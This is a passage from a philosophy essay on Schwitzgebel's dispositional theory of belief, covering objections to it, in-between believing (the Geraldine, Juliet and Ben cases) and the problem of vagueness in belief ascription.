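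One of Moore and Botterill's own examples fits this reply better than it fits their argument. They imagine someone who learned in a geology course that the rocks under an old tin mine also contain lithium. Her belief is inert for years, until industry urgently needs lithium for batteries and the belief becomes actively connected with many desires. Moore and Botterill use the case to show that a belief can move from one of their classes to another. A dispositionalist will say that she was disposed all along to take an interest in the mine if lithium became valuable, and that this condition has now been met. This explains why we naturally say that her belief has stayed the same while the market has changed. Schwitzgebel remarks that with narrow attitudes the pattern lies mostly in what would happen, not in what does. The belief about Napoleon is presumably an extreme case.

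However, the reply raises a problem. To work out that someone might wear plaid dungarees to repel a suitor, we have to start from the content of the belief and ask what it would make sense to do if plaid dungarees were hideous and one wanted to be repulsive. We don't recall a typical response, as we might recall that tigers have stripes. Moore and Botterill say that this content is what matters most about a belief, and that what people do with it depends on everything else about them. So the reply gives nearly every belief a rich pattern of dispositions, but it makes "stereotype" a rather misleading name for the pattern. This is awkward for Schwitzgebel but doesn't refute his account, because he never set out to explain belief without mentioning what a person believes.

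Schwitzgebel suggested to Owens in correspondence in 2011 that the necessary conditions could be part of the dispositions themselves. Owens objects that the stereotype for believing that there is beer in the fridge would then include a disposition to stand on one's head and sing "My Way", if one thought there was a million-dollar prize for anyone who had beer and could do this. Almost any action would belong to the stereotype under some condition. Excuses would also be unnecessary, since stingy Joe would match the stereotype by hiding his beer just as well as a generous man would by sharing it.

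The singing seems harmless, because a believer really does have a disposition to sing under those bizarre conditions that a non-believer lacks, though it lies at the far edge of the cluster. The point about excuses is stronger. For stinginess, it no longer matters much whether we say that Joe has an excuse or that he has a more complicated disposition. Schwitzgebel already said in his earlier paper that we can choose how many conditions to state and how many to leave tacit. But we can never state them all, and we still need excuses for the ones we leave out, which will usually include a blackout or a paralysed tongue.

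Schwitzgebel also suggested to Owens that a belief could have "mini-stereotypes" for different types of people. The belief that Jill is single, for example, might have one for people who want to date her and another for people who want to avoid her. Owens thinks this leads step by step to a separate stereotype for every individual. He would give up stereotypes and speak only of a person's dispositional profile, meaning all her dispositions to act, think and feel. On his view, a whole set of beliefs, desires and traits corresponds to a whole profile, and we can't say what it is to have one belief considered alone. His examples don't seem to require going this far, because we can still ask about one belief while taking other facts as given. To decide whether the lottery winner believes that those are the numbers, we assume that they are on her ticket and that she would like to be rich, and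 ask what difference the belief would make.

### What groups dispositions into a belief

Joe is disposed to go to the fridge when he wants a beer, to be surprised if he finds none there, to hum while he shaves and to sneeze in bright sunlight. The first two dispositions belong to his belief that there is beer in the fridge, and the other two do not. Curry (2023), in *Why dispositionalism needs interpretivism*, argues that a dispositionalist can explain this difference only by bringing in the people who interpret Joe.

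Curry holds that people ascribe beliefs using models, which are pictures of how somebody would tend to act, think and feel if they took the world to be a certain way, and that to believe something is to live in a pattern that fits such a model. Krzysztof Posłajko criticised this view in *Folk Psychological Models and the Metaphysics of Belief* (2023), objecting that interpretivists have to explain how interpretation helps to make beliefs what they are, while dispositionalists do not. He wrote that nothing in the dispositionalism of Ryle or Schwitzgebel requires beliefs to depend on anyone's ascribing them.

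Curry replies that dispositionalists do have the burden, because they say that to believe is to have the appropriate dispositions and must therefore say which ones are appropriate. They need a principle that assigns dispositions to beliefs and unites the dispositions assigned to each one, while allowing people with very different dispositions to share a belief. One candidate is that Joe's dispositions belong together because a single inner state produces them. Curry argues that we might then as well say that the belief is that state, and the account would no longer be superficial. Another candidate is that evolution or individual development selected the dispositions for some purpose. What Joe believes now would then depend on facts about the past, and Curry thinks that people who accept this should be interpretivists anyway.

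The remaining candidate is the interpreter's model. Curry points out that Schwitzgebel already uses one, because a dispositional stereotype "grounded in folk psychology" is a kind of interpretive model. Curry concludes that if believing is just matching such a model, there could be no beliefs without interpreters who have the models.

Curry compares belief with nutritiousness. A peach would contain the same chemicals if there were no digestive systems, but there would be no principled reason to call some of them nutrients. Similarly, people might have all the dispositions they have now in a world without interpreters, but there would be no reason to pick out some groups of them as beliefs. Fructose is different because people named it but did not make it a single kind of sugar. Curry thus accepts Moore and Botterill's contrast between beliefs of this sort and natural kinds like tigers, at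 least if natural kinds must be independent of interpreters, and builds his theory on it.

Posłajko had already criticised this comparison. He thinks it is part of the idea of being nutritious that nothing could be nutritious without organisms to nourish, but it is far from obvious that nothing could have a belief without interpreters. He also argues that a theory of how people ascribe beliefs leaves open what beliefs are. Someone who thinks beliefs are useful fictions could agree that we ascribe them using models. So could someone who thinks beliefs are sentences in the head, and they could regard the models as rough guides to those sentences. In his view, "model-dependence" only labels the relation that Curry needs to explain.

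Curry seems right that something has to group the dispositions, but it isn't clear that only interpreters could do it. Ruth Barcan Marcus proposed in 1990 that to believe something is to be disposed to act as if it were so, given one's desires and circumstances. On this proposal, the content of the belief determines which dispositions belong together. Going to the fridge makes sense if there is beer there, but humming has nothing to do with it. Curry objects that Marcus's formula is too imprecise to specify which dispositions belong to a belief, and that it doesn't explain how someone can have some of them and lack others. The objection is fair, but folk psychology isn't precise either, and the way we devised the case of the suitor looks much like an application of her formula.

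Curry's conclusion that beliefs could not exist without interpreters is also stronger than his argument supports. We can use our stereotype of hot temper to say that a particular mammoth was hot-tempered, even if no one had that stereotype at the time. Our interest in that pattern rather than another depends on us, but the pattern itself was there, as Curry says of the patterns we single out as beliefs. Even the peach is a doubtful example, because calling it nutritious arguably means that it would nourish an animal that ate it. A peach could then be nutritious in a world without animals, just as salt would be soluble in a world without water.

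Curry continues the argument in *Beliefs Are Real(ly for Social Animals)* (2025) with the example of Alicja, who says that her friends Jan and Lena think Poland will qualify for the World Cup. Curry holds that Jan and Lena are alike in fitting Alicja's model of that belief, which helps her predict what they will bet on and how disappointed they will be. Posłajko objects that this tells us about Alicja rather than about Jan and Lena. He thinks that to show believers form a real kind, we would need evidence that the people to whom we ascribe a belief share properties from which we can predict others, a point he returns to in *Defending Minimal Non-Realism*. A dispositionalist can agree with part of this. If Jan and Lena both fit the model, they must have some dispositions that fit it, but we would have to observe whether those let us predict further ones.

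### Why these members and not others

In *Against dispositionalism*, Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017) complain that Schwitzgebel never explains why a belief has the stereotype it has. For example, he says that sincere assertion is central to most beliefs but not to a man's belief that he is God's gift to women, and doesn't explain the difference.

Their main illustration is a card-sorting task that Jerome Bruner and his colleagues described in 1956. People who had to make a pile of spades and clubs were much faster and made fewer mistakes than people who had to make a pile of cards that were neither diamonds nor hearts, although the two piles contain the same cards. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum explain the difference by the structure of what people represent. Someone in the slower group recognises a spade and then has to work out that it is neither a diamond nor a heart. A dispositionalist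 could say that believing one has the first task includes being disposed to sort quickly, and believing one has the second includes being disposed to sort slowly. But Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum then ask where these dispositions come from.

Schwitzgebel's explanation of why people associate certain dispositions with a belief starts from our reasons for ascribing beliefs. In his 2025 paper, he argues that we ascribe them because we care about what people would do, feel and infer. For example, we want to know what a friend thinks of plaid dungarees so that we don't give her a pair for her birthday, and perhaps because our new boyfriend wears them. His earlier paper argues that the stereotypes also reflect how we think people ought to think and behave, which helps explain why nearly every stereotype includes drawing obvious conclusions. Similar considerations might explain the stereotype for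 a man's belief that he is God's gift to women. We use that phrase to describe how he treats women and what he expects from them, and he can act and feel this way without ever putting the belief into words.

The other question is why a person who has some of the dispositions usually has the rest, and why those dispositions take the form they do. Schwitzgebel leaves this to psychology, as he does with extraversion. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum reply that we should let our best explanations of the facts about belief determine what we take beliefs to be. If those explanations appeal to inner representations, the representations can't be a mere mechanism behind the belief. This follows only if the word "belief" is meant to name what explains the pattern, and Schwitzgebel thinks it is meant to describe the pattern. But the sorting task does show a limit of his account. Folk psychology might have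 led us to guess that the second group would be slower, since most people find negatives awkward, but the stereotype doesn't explain why negatives are awkward.

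## Partial matches and in-between believing

Schwitzgebel imagines a mother, Geraldine, whose teenage son, Adam, smokes marijuana. Over lunch she criticises a friend's parenting because his daughter uses drugs, and sincerely says that Adam has no such problem. But when Adam comes home at two in the morning with bloodshot eyes, she feels afraid, accuses him of smoking pot and sees through his denials. Schwitzgebel thinks that neither "yes" nor "no" is the right answer to whether Geraldine believes that Adam smokes marijuana.

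He calls her condition in-between believing. *In-Between Believing* (Schwitzgebel 2001) defines this as the condition of a person when it is not quite accurate to say either that she believes a proposition or that she fails to believe it. She has too many of the dispositions in the stereotype for us to simply deny that she has the belief, but she deviates from it too much, without an excuse, for us to simply say that she has it. Joe, silenced by a gunman, is not an in-between case, because his deviation is excused.

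Some readers will object that, as a matter of logic, Geraldine must either believe that Adam smokes marijuana or not believe it. Schwitzgebel, in *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* (2010), finds it convenient to drop that principle, but he offers a translation for anyone who wants to keep it. It is false that Geraldine believes Adam smokes marijuana, false that she believes he doesn't, and true that she in-between believes each.

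### Ignorance, middling confidence and changes of mind

We could know everything about Geraldine and still be unable to give a simple answer about what she believes, unlike the many cases where we hesitate because we don't know enough about the person. Schwitzgebel compares cases like hers to a computer that is almost always stable but tends to crash after a print job. Its owner knows exactly when it crashes. He might call it stable if his son wants to play games on a plane, and unstable if a friend wants to print her dissertation, but to describe it most carefully he would say when it crashes and when it doesn't.

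Geraldine is not moderately confident either. Schwitzgebel counts low confidence as one way of falling short of a stereotype. If Joe were only fairly sure he had beer, he might tell his guest "let me check". But he would be consistently hesitant, like the skater who tests the ice with her foot, whereas Geraldine is confident at lunch and confident of the opposite at two in the morning.

Adam's mother has conflicting dispositions at the same time, which counts against the more tempting view that she keeps changing her mind. Schwitzgebel asks what she believes, on that view, while she is working hard on a client's account and not thinking about Adam. She is then disposed both to deny that he smokes if her friend telephones and to suspect him if he walks in looking dazed. If she had really changed her mind, she would have lost one of these dispositions. For example, a mother who stops suspecting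 her son because she learns that his eyes were red from hay fever won't start again the next time he comes home late in June.

### Four divided people

Schwitzgebel's other examples include Ellen, a twenty-year-old who studied Spanish for four years at school; Juliet, a white American philosophy professor who has examined the research on race and intelligence; and Ben, who has read an email saying that the bridge he takes to work will be closed for a month. The table lists some dispositions that fit each belief and some that don't.

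| Person and belief | Dispositions that match | Dispositions that do not match |
|---|---|---|
| Ellen: all Spanish nouns ending in "a" are feminine | Cheerfully agrees when someone says so; would take that side in a debate | Correctly treats "anarquista" as masculine when the anarchist is a man; would stop agreeing if such a word came to mind |
| Geraldine: Adam smokes marijuana | Feels afraid when he comes home late; sees through his denials; would tell her therapist so in a certain mood | Denies it to her friend; defends Adam when her husband is worried; would take back what she told the therapist |
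| Juliet: all races are equally intelligent | Argues for it sincerely and well; is shocked by openly racist opinions | Thinks that some students look bright on the first day of term, but never the black ones; is more surprised by a clever remark from a black student; needs more evidence to think a black job applicant intelligent |
| Ben: the bridge is closed | Realises on reading the email that he needs another route; remembers the email when he sees the bridge | Sets off on the old route two days running; allows no extra time; persuades his wife to fetch the dry cleaning, although his new route goes past the cleaner's |

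Ellen could probably resolve her in-between state in a minute. She has never compared her rule with the exceptions she already uses, and if she did, she would come to match the stereotype for believing that not all these nouns are feminine. Reflection is less likely to help Geraldine, who has a motive for not thinking the matter through. Juliet has already reflected. She may know all about her reactions and try to correct them by interpreting black students' comments generously, but she can't be vigilant all the time, and her efforts are sometimes condescending.

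Ben has no motive for his mistake and no theory to defend, so his case seems the least like the others. Many people would say he believes the bridge is closed and keeps forgetting. Schwitzgebel allows that Ben may fully believe it for a moment as he reads the email, when all his dispositions match the stereotype, and then slip back into an in-between state. He also holds that Ben *knows* all along that the bridge is closed, because knowing is a capacity, which Ben has, and believing is a tendency, which he lacks. Most epistemologists think nobody can know something without believing it, so this is a considerable drawback of treating Ben as an in-between case.

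### Is there anything more to find out?

Once we know all of Geraldine's relevant dispositions, Schwitzgebel says, "the case is closed", and there is nothing further to discover about what she really believes. In Schwitzgebel's later paper he counts this as an advantage over deeper theories, which leave us wondering whether Juliet's belief box contains an egalitarian sentence, a racist one or both. (In that paper her divided reactions concern beauty.)

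This claim leaves room to learn more about Geraldine's mind. Schwitzgebel expects us to ask why she matches the stereotype in some ways and not others, and he thinks this is a good subject for scientific research. But the answers would explain her condition without revealing a belief that we had missed.

Rowbottom (2007), in *«In-Between Believing» and Degrees of Belief*, tried to produce a counterexample from Ryle's list of what people do when they believe that the ice is thin. Imagine a prankster who is sure the ice is thin and would love to see somebody fall through it. He tells himself that the ice is thin, skates warily, shudders and pictures disasters, but he doesn't tell anyone else, contradict people who say the ice is safe, or warn other skaters. We might think his dispositions are divided like Geraldine's. Rowbottom concludes that there was a further truth about the skater's belief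 underneath the mixed dispositions.

The example shows that we can't just count the items on a list, but Schwitzgebel never said that we could. The prankster's malice excuses his silence, as Joe's stinginess did. We also discover the malice by learning more about his dispositions, such as how delighted he would be by a splash. If we learned more about Geraldine's dispositions, we would find no hidden plan that explained her denials at lunch.

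Still, people keep asking what she *really* believes. Schwitzgebel explains this by our need for others to be predictable. We are similarly uneasy when someone loves ice cream on some days and detests it on others for no apparent reason, and we want to know whether she really likes it. Even if this is why we ask, the question may still have an answer, and Rowbottom and the representationalists each offer one.

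### Rowbottom's shifting degrees of belief

Rowbottom argues that Schwitzgebel gave up on credences, or degrees of belief, too quickly. How confident we are of something depends on our background information. D(*p* | *b*) is the degree of belief that someone has, or would have, in *p* when her background information is *b*. A person can have D(*p* | *b*₁) = 0 and D(*p* | *b*₂) = 1 at the same time, and she will then firmly deny *p* in one situation and firmly assert it in another. Rowbottom suggests that in-between believing might just be having a degree of belief that is very sensitive to context, and he says this covers Ellen and Geraldine too.

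Rowbottom, in *How Might Degrees of Belief Shift?*, describes two ways a person's confidence can change. One is through a change in information, as when someone in an office hears a knock and becomes confident that somebody is outside. The other is through a change of mood while the information stays the same. His example of the second is Antonio, another of Schwitzgebel's characters, who feels certain that God is involved when a child is born and finds the idea foolish when the church gossips have invaded his house.

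Suppose, with invented numbers, that Geraldine's degree of belief that Adam smokes marijuana is 0.95 when he comes in at two in the morning and 0.05 at lunch the next day. New information could explain the rise, since she has just seen his eyes, but it can't so easily explain the fall, because at lunch she presumably still remembers them. Rowbottom would do better to say that fear raises her degree of belief in the night and pride or embarrassment lowers it at lunch. This is a good explanation of part of her behaviour, because it explains why her fear, her accusation and her refusal to believe Adam come together, which a list of her dispositions doesn't.

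Rowbottom replies that her degree of belief may have a settled value when she is at her desk thinking about the client's account, and shift only when something triggers it. He thinks that when we say what a moody person believes, we normally mean what she believes when calm. Suppose that for Geraldine this value is 0.3. Anyone who knew only this number would expect her to sound a little doubtful if her friend rang, and would be wrong. She may also be just as calm at lunch as at her desk, in which case there is no single calm value to report.

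To predict what Geraldine will do, we also need her degrees of belief at lunch, in the hall at night and in the therapist's office. That gives us a list of how confident she would be in various situations, which is a large part of what Schwitzgebel asked for. Rowbottom says that D(*p* | *b*) can be described as the degree of belief a person is disposed to have. So his account adds useful numbers to the description of her dispositions but doesn't give us a reason to pick any one number as what she really believes.

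Juliet is a harder case for Rowbottom. Schwitzgebel imagines her marking a black student's essay on racial equality, agreeing with its conclusion but giving it a lower mark than it deserves. No single degree of belief seems to explain both. Rowbottom answers that Juliet may be mistaken about how strongly she believes in equality, since feelings of conviction are a poor guide, or that her degree of belief may be fluctuating too fast for her to notice. He admits that it would be very hard to tell rapid fluctuation from an odd set of dispositions, and he claims only that fluctuation is a serious possibility in some of these cases. It is a serious possibility for Geraldine, but the main reason to suppose that Juliet's degree of belief fluctuates as she marks the essay is that the theory requires it.

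### Storage, access and separate stores

Schwitzgebel (2025), in *Representational Realism and the Problem of Tacit Belief*, attributes a thesis he calls Discreteness to representationalists such as Fodor and Mandelbaum. According to this thesis, a representation is either present in a mental system or absent from it, with only brief or rare exceptions. If believing is having a stored representation, Geraldine should normally either have the belief or not. He therefore thinks cases like hers are a serious problem for representationalism.

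Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum reply that he overlooks the difference between failing to store something and failing to access it. Someone who can't recall an old acquaintance's name but picks it out from a list still has it stored. Access also comes in degrees, because more or fewer mental processes can use a representation, and they may do so easily or only with a prompt. So a representation can be wholly present and still affect only some of what a person does.

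They add that people store their beliefs in separate fragments. The philosopher David Lewis once believed that Nassau Street ran north to south, that the railway ran east to west, and that the two were parallel. On their view, he could believe all three because he stored them separately and didn't bring them together. They say that Juliet likewise has an egalitarian belief that she uses when she speaks and consciously plans, and a racist belief that affects her low-level behaviour. They say much the same about Geraldine, but think Ben has simply failed to access what he read in the email.

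This is a convincing account of what happens to Ben at the bridge. He might learn from a barrier across the road that the bridge is closed, but not that he had read an email about it, so he must have kept that information somewhere. We can similarly say that Ellen retrieves the rule when someone asks about it, and the gender of "anarquista" when she needs the word.

The explanation of Juliet is less convincing, because her dispositions don't divide so neatly. She underrates black applicants when choosing an office manager, which takes conscious planning, but she also recoils from racist remarks without stopping to think. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum could suppose that both beliefs affect both kinds of behaviour, but they would then need evidence about when each belief is active. Without it, they could explain any mixture of dispositions by adding another store.

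Moore and Botterill divide the cases differently. They think some involve poor access and others, such as Antonio's, involve contradictory beliefs. They put Ben and Juliet in a third group, in which a conscious belief conflicts with a state that works below the level of consciousness. Ben, groggy in the early morning, may just be driving to work out of habit. But they use easier versions of the cases. Their Ben works out how much longer his journey will take, whereas Schwitzgebel's Ben forgets to allow extra time and sends his wife to the dry cleaner's, and neither mistake is a driving habit. They also use the Juliet whose reactions concern beauty, and describe her discordant responses as physiological. That doesn't cover the professor who consciously thinks that one applicant seems brighter than another.

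### Two beliefs, or one belief and something else

If Juliet does have two conflicting representations, Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum say that she has two conflicting beliefs, and they think that saying so tells us something true about how her mind is organised. In *The Nature of Belief From a Philosophical Perspective*, Schwitzgebel accepts that people might have contradictory representations but denies that they can have contradictory beliefs, because nobody can match the stereotypes for believing in equality and for believing in inequality at once, any more than someone can be both an extravert and an introvert. He adds that if we said Juliet believed both, we would have to explain in which respects she acts like an egalitarian and in which she doesn't. He thinks the claim that she believes both would add nothing to that explanation.

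Schwitzgebel has a better argument, however. He notes that representationalists don't count every representation as a belief. Those in the early stages of vision, for example, aren't beliefs, because they aren't connected widely enough with the rest of the mind. This leaves open how widely a representation must be connected to count as a belief. Juliet's racist representation, if she has one, affects her grading, her surprise and her hiring decisions but not her arguments. It therefore plays only part of the role of a belief, so her case is still in-between. Moore and Botterill don't settle the matter either, since they call the state that conflicts with the conscious belief a belief "or belief-like" state.

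This argument also weakens Schwitzgebel's own case against representationalism. If a representation can be wholly present yet only partly play the role of a belief, then a representationalist can accept in-between believing. Schwitzgebel concedes as much when he says that the yes-or-no picture comes from metaphors like the belief box and not from the theory itself. People like Geraldine are a problem only for representationalists who insist that a person either believes something or doesn't.

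The philosopher Tamar Gendler calls the discordant part an "alief", meaning an automatic or habitual response. She argues that aliefs change in response to habit, not in response to evidence as beliefs do. A man who trembles on a glass floor high above the ground believes that it will hold him, but he has an alief that it won't. On this view, Juliet simply believes that the races are equally intelligent, and her racist reactions are aliefs.

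Schwitzgebel agrees about the man on the glass floor, whose deviation is narrow and arguably excused. But he doubts that evidence separates the two kinds of response that cleanly. If he starts parking in a new place, he may immediately start walking in a new direction when he leaves the office, without thinking about it. He also suspects that many liberals would be very slow to give up their sincere statements about racial equality in the face of good contrary evidence. Juliet's discordant responses also include judgements about particular people, which look much more like beliefs than trembling does. "Alief" is a useful word for the trembling, but applying it to Juliet's responses sets aside the part of her outlook that matters most to her students.

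### What evidence could help

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum think that experiments can reveal which beliefs people have stored because, other things being equal, retrieving a stored belief should take less time than working something out. A person who has stored "there are eight planets" should confirm it faster than "there are fewer than 127 planets". They acknowledge that speed alone isn't decisive, since it can take longer to remember an old password than to judge an obvious claim one has never considered. In *Representational Realism and the Problem of Tacit Belief*, Schwitzgebel is more doubtful. If someone answers a question about beer in her fridge faster than a question about Lucky Lager, a brand of beer, the difference may only reflect how long she takes to process the words.

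Prompts seem more promising for divided cases. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum recommend finding out when a person can recall something and when she can only recognise it. We could extend this to Ben by asking him at breakfast whether anything is different about his drive. If he immediately changes his route, leaves earlier and offers to collect the dry cleaning, this suggests he had one stored fact that he wasn't using. If he changes his route but still leaves at the usual time, he may have acquired the dispositions separately, or he may just not have thought it through. For Juliet, we could see whether her surprise, grading and hiring all change together when she learns how well her black students have done, or whether she has to unlearn each reaction separately. We might expect them to change together if a single stored belief lay behind them all.

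A dispositionalist could accept such results as evidence about the mechanism. Schwitzgebel went further in *Dispositionalism vs Representationalism* (2016), writing that he would abandon dispositionalism if scientists ever found the structure that people have when they believe, say, that their daughter is at school. This is surprising, because he denies that Andi believes giraffes are born six feet tall, whatever sentence a scanner finds in her head. Perhaps he was imagining a structure that people have only when they also have the usual dispositions. Geraldine's case shows why that condition would matter. If a scan found "Adam smokes marijuana" stored in her brain, it might explain her fear at two in the morning, but her husband would still need to know that she will deny it at breakfast.

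## The objection that "well enough" is vague

Geraldine's dispositions conflict, but dispositions can also fade. Schwitzgebel gives the example of his phone number at his last apartment in Berkeley. Soon after he moved out, he could recite it easily. Later it took more effort, and sometimes he couldn't recall it. By the time he wrote about it, he needed a prompt. He expected that one day he would only be able to pick the number out of a list, and that in ten years he might have forgotten it altogether. At the start he surely believed that this was his old number, and once he has forgotten it he won't, but when does he stop believing it?

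On Schwitzgebel's definition, a believer matches the stereotype to an appropriate degree and in appropriate respects. This doesn't specify the moment when someone starts to believe, so an opponent can use it to construct a sorites paradox.

### A number forgotten one day at a time

Instant recall, slow recall, recall with a hint, recognition from a list and complete ignorance are too far apart for the paradox. Someone could sensibly say that the belief ends when a person needs a hint. But these are only labels for stretches of a gradual process. Suppose that Leah moves out of a flat with the number 555-0142 and takes ten years, or about 3,650 days, to forget it. From one day to the next, almost nothing changes. Perhaps the digits come a hundredth of a second later, or she needs a hint on one more occasion in a thousand. So small a change surely can't end a belief. The opponent then argues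 as follows:

- On day 1, Leah believes that her old number was 555-0142.
- If she believes it on day 1, she believes it on day 2.
- If she believes it on day 2, she believes it on day 3.
- And so on, up to day 3,650.
- So on day 3,650 Leah believes that her old number was 555-0142.

By then she has no idea what the number was, so the conclusion is false. We can also run the argument backwards from the last day and "prove" that she didn't believe it even on the day she moved out.

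This is a version of the sorites paradox, named after the Greek word for a heap. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) traces it to Eubulides in the fourth century BC. One grain of wheat doesn't make a heap, and one more grain never seems to make the difference, so a million grains don't make a heap either. Any word produces the paradox if it applies at one end of a series but not at the other, and neighbours in the series differ only slightly.

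We can't avoid this vagueness by talking about Leah's confidence instead of her belief. As Schwitzgebel notes, forgetting is not usually a smooth loss of confidence. On the same day, Leah may be certain of the number if she gets the right prompt and have no idea if she doesn't.

### The cut-off and the weights

Suppose we stipulated that a score M of at least 0.65 is a close enough match. If all of Leah's dispositions faded at the same rate, this would end the argument, because her score would drop below 0.65 on a particular day. But dispositions can fade at different rates.

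Omar and Tess also used to live in the flat. Omar says the number as soon as anyone asks and recognises it in print, but when he tries to ring the flat, he usually dials a different number without noticing. Tess dials the right number and is puzzled if she sees a friend dial a different one, but she can rarely say the number or pick it out of a list. Let us say Omar has 0.9 of the dispositions that concern speech and recognition and 0.3 of those that concern practice, and Tess has the reverse.

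| Weighting | Omar's score | Tess's score |
|---|---|---|
| Speech and practice count equally | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Speech counts double | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Practice counts double | 0.5 | 0.7 |

With a cut-off of 0.65, neither Omar nor Tess believes it under equal weighting, only Omar does if speech counts double, and only Tess does if practice counts double. So even with a precise cut-off, we still can't say who has the belief. Lowering the cut-off to 0.5 would count them both as believers, but the same problem would arise for other pairs of people.

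The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* has a riddle of the same kind. If you cut one head off a two-headed man, have you decapitated him? The question is hard because we have never settled whether "decapitate" means to remove a head or to leave someone without one. The difficulty isn't one of degree, since we can count the heads exactly.

Schwitzgebel accepts vagueness of both kinds. He describes a "multidimensional spectrum" of cases between having all the dispositions and having none, and he doubts that any sharp line divides it. The vagueness is greater because a person can have a single disposition to some extent, as Leah does when the number comes to her on most days but not all.

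### Three theories of "she believes it"

Schwitzgebel calls himself a logical pluralist, meaning that he would choose a logic to suit the subject, and he doesn't tie his account to any one theory of vagueness. But he has to reject the argument about Leah somehow, and each of the main theories would have a drawback for him.

Epistemicists, of whom Timothy Williamson is the best known, think that vague words have sharp boundaries which we can't discover. On their view, there was a last day on which Leah believed it, say day 1,204, so one step in the argument is false. Williamson holds that the boundary depends on how speakers are disposed to use the word, in a way too complicated for anyone to work out. He explains our ignorance by arguing that knowledge requires a margin for error. If we said on day 1,204 that Leah believed it, we would be right, but we would have said the same on day 1,205,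 when her condition was nearly identical, and been wrong. We would therefore have been right on day 1,204 only by luck, and so wouldn't have known that she believed it.

Epistemicism has the great advantage of keeping ordinary logic intact, but it fits badly with Schwitzgebel's claim that once we know all of a person's dispositions there is nothing further to report. If it is right, someone could know every one of Leah's dispositions on day 1,204 and still not know whether she believed it. An epistemicist could reply that the missing fact is about where the habits of millions of speakers have put the boundary of the word "believes", not about Leah's mind. This reply preserves the idea that there is no hidden belief inside her, but it conflicts with what Schwitzgebel says about Geraldine, which is that we can't answer yes or no because there is no such answer, not because we don't know it.

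The theory is even harder to accept in the cases of Omar and Tess, because our use of "believes" would have to determine exactly how much dialling a number counts compared with saying it, though hardly anyone has considered the question. Epistemicists reply that people who find this incredible overestimate how much of meaning depends on what anyone decides.

Supervaluationists, such as Kit Fine, hold that we could make a vague word precise in many acceptable ways. A statement is true if it is true on all of them, false if it is false on all of them, and otherwise neither. "Leah believes it" is then true on day 1, false on day 3,650, and neither for a long time in between. Since the acceptable ways can differ in their weights as well as their cut-offs, the theory applies as easily to Omar and Tess as to Leah. It also doesn't require hidden facts.

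This theory does have some odd results. "There was a last day on which Leah believed it" is true, because she has a last day wherever we draw a precise boundary. Yet we can't truly say of any particular day that it was the last. Similarly, "Geraldine either believes that Adam smokes marijuana or doesn't" is true, although neither half is true on its own. Schwitzgebel would rather give up the principle behind that sentence. He could do so by adopting a variant of the theory that, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Burgess and Humberstone proposed in 1987.

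Schwitzgebel would still have to say which cut-offs and weights are acceptable, and "acceptable" is about as vague as "appropriate" was. He expects this, remarking that there will be cases between determinately believing something and only in-between believing it, so naming the middle region doesn't give it sharp boundaries.

On the remaining theory, truth comes in degrees. "Leah believes it" might be 0.8 true after one year and 0.1 true after nine. In one common version, an "if ... then" sentence falls short of complete truth only by the amount of truth lost between its first part and its second. Over the 3,649 steps from day 1 to day 3,650, the truth of "Leah believes it" falls from 1 to 0, so the average step in the argument is about 0.9997 true. Each step seems true because it is almost completely true, but the small shortfalls add up to a false conclusion. This explanation is appealing,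 and it seems especially well suited to an account on which people match stereotypes to a greater or lesser extent.

But a scale from 0 to 1 puts everyone in a single order, and there seems to be no fact about whether Omar or Tess is closer to believing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also notes that, on the usual rules, when "Leah believes it" is 0.5 true, so is "Leah believes it and she doesn't". Schwitzgebel probably wouldn't welcome this result, since he says he would hardly understand someone who called his computer both reliable and unreliable. Mark Sainsbury objected that "you do not improve a bad idea by iterating it", since the theory replaces one sharp line with infinitely many, such as the line between sentences that are at least 0.5 true and those that are less.

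Supervaluationism without the principle that Geraldine must either believe or not seems the easiest of these for Schwitzgebel to accept, mainly because it lets him leave the weights open. But it still revises logic, and some philosophers will think a theory of belief shouldn't need to do that.

### Honest people, known numbers and lies

Schwitzgebel replies to the vagueness objection by comparing "believes" with words for character traits. In Schwitzgebel's examples, Villia is scrupulously honest except about her dating life, and Tim is stubborn on weekdays and compliant at weekends. Whether Villia is honest can't be adequately answered with a plain yes or no. We don't conclude from this that honesty doesn't exist, or that a theory of honesty fails unless it supplies a cut-off.

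This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that vagueness by itself ruins a definition. Schwitzgebel goes further and says that vagueness makes talk about belief more useful, because we can adapt it to our needs. He needs to be careful here, since people who praise vagueness are often praising generality. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, "red" saves us from having to find out whether a sweater is scarlet because the word covers a wide range of shades, but this doesn't explain why the range should have blurred edges. The example of Omar and Tess suggests a better defence. To make "believes" precise, we would have to decide in advance how to weigh every possible mixture of dispositions, and we have managed well without doing so.

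The comparison with honesty helps less with principles that treat belief as a yes-or-no condition. Most epistemologists hold that knowing something requires believing it. Many people would say that to lie is to assert something one believes to be false. If there is no answer to whether Leah believes that her old number was 555-0142, there may also be no answer to whether she knows it, or to whether she is lying when she tells a caller that it was never hers.

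Schwitzgebel would give up the principle that knowledge requires belief, as he does for Ben and the closed bridge. In *Knowing That P Without Believing That P*, Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel (2011) complain that philosophers treat the principle as obvious and rarely argue for it, and they offer cases in which someone plausibly knows a thing without determinately believing it. A non-trivial percentage of the people they surveyed agreed that this was possible. *God Knows (but Does God Believe?)* (2013) adds four studies and concludes that the principle doesn't deserve to be the default view. Such surveys show how some people use the words, which is hardly enough to refute the principle but does make it harder to call obvious.

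Separating knowledge from belief doesn't make knowledge precise. If knowing the number is a capacity to produce it, Leah loses that capacity just as gradually, and the same argument applies to "knows". So the vagueness of knowledge doesn't come only from belief.

A principle can also be true even if both its main terms are vague. No child is an adult, although neither "child" nor "adult" has a sharp boundary, because wherever we draw the line for one, we draw the line for the other to match. Someone who thinks that knowledge requires belief can say the same about "knows" and "believes". That principle can then still be true, and the vagueness only leaves Leah's case unsettled in the middle years, when it is unclear anyway whether she knows the number.

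Lying is more troublesome, because we blame people for it. When Geraldine tells her friend at lunch that Adam doesn't use drugs, she is in between believing and not believing that he does. If lying is asserting what one believes to be false, it is indeterminate whether she is lying. This is surely wrong, since she is speaking sincerely.

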